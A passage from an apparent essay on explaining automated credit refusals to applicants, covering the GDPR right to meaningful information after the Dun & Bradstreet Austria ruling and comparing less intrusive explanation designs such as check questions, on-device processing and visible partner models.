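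The GDPR already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that this right entitled her to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, which procedure and principles had actually been applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this standard, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

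The words "actually applied" rule out an inaccurate explanation that the lender's system has found to be convincing. But the standard concerns the explanation, so the lender doesn't have to prove that a particular applicant understood it. The right therefore supports testing explanations on people and helping those who are confused. It neither requires lenders to watch applicants' faces nor gives them permission to do so.

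### Less intrusive designs

Buttons and typed questions are the simplest alternative. They let the explainee decide what to disclose and when, but the system misses people who don't realise they are lost, and those who realise it but don't click or type anything.

Check questions reach some of these people. The lender's system could ask the applicant which of her loans it had counted, and her answer would show what she had understood and also reveal the outdated car loan. Answering takes time and can feel like an exam, particularly just after a refusal. It also creates a new record, and a lender might later use a correct answer as proof that she had understood and accepted its terms. The lender should therefore use the answers only for the explanation and then delete them.

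Processing on the person's own device keeps the recording away from the lender. Her phone could analyse the video and send only a request to rephrase. This reduces the damage from leaks and makes the data harder to reuse, but developers lose the recordings they need to check whether the detector fails for some groups. It doesn't prevent manipulation, because the lender needs only the request to rephrase to wear her down. The AI Act's ban also makes no exception for processing on the device.

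A visible partner model goes further by showing the explainee what the system has concluded about her, perhaps that she has understood the 40% limit but not which loans count towards it, and letting her correct this. Some tutoring programs use something similar, called an open learner model. Making the model visible removes the secrecy and lets a quiet expert avoid an explanation meant for novices.

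If people can correct the system's estimate of what they understand, an applicant who wrongly believes that the lender rejected her for her age may mark the real reason as understood. The system could immediately accept any correction that lowers its estimate of her understanding, but ask a question to test this understanding before accepting one that raises it. The design also needs a partner model that people can read, which is easier with SNAPE-PM's list of facts than with a language model.

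Masters and colleagues would remove more of the conversation. They recommend that systems present only relevant information in a standard format, minimize human-like qualities, provide the full data behind a decision on request, and let people make their own comparisons. The applicant would get a table of her loans beside the limit. If she knew how to read it, the table would have exposed the error without monitoring her.
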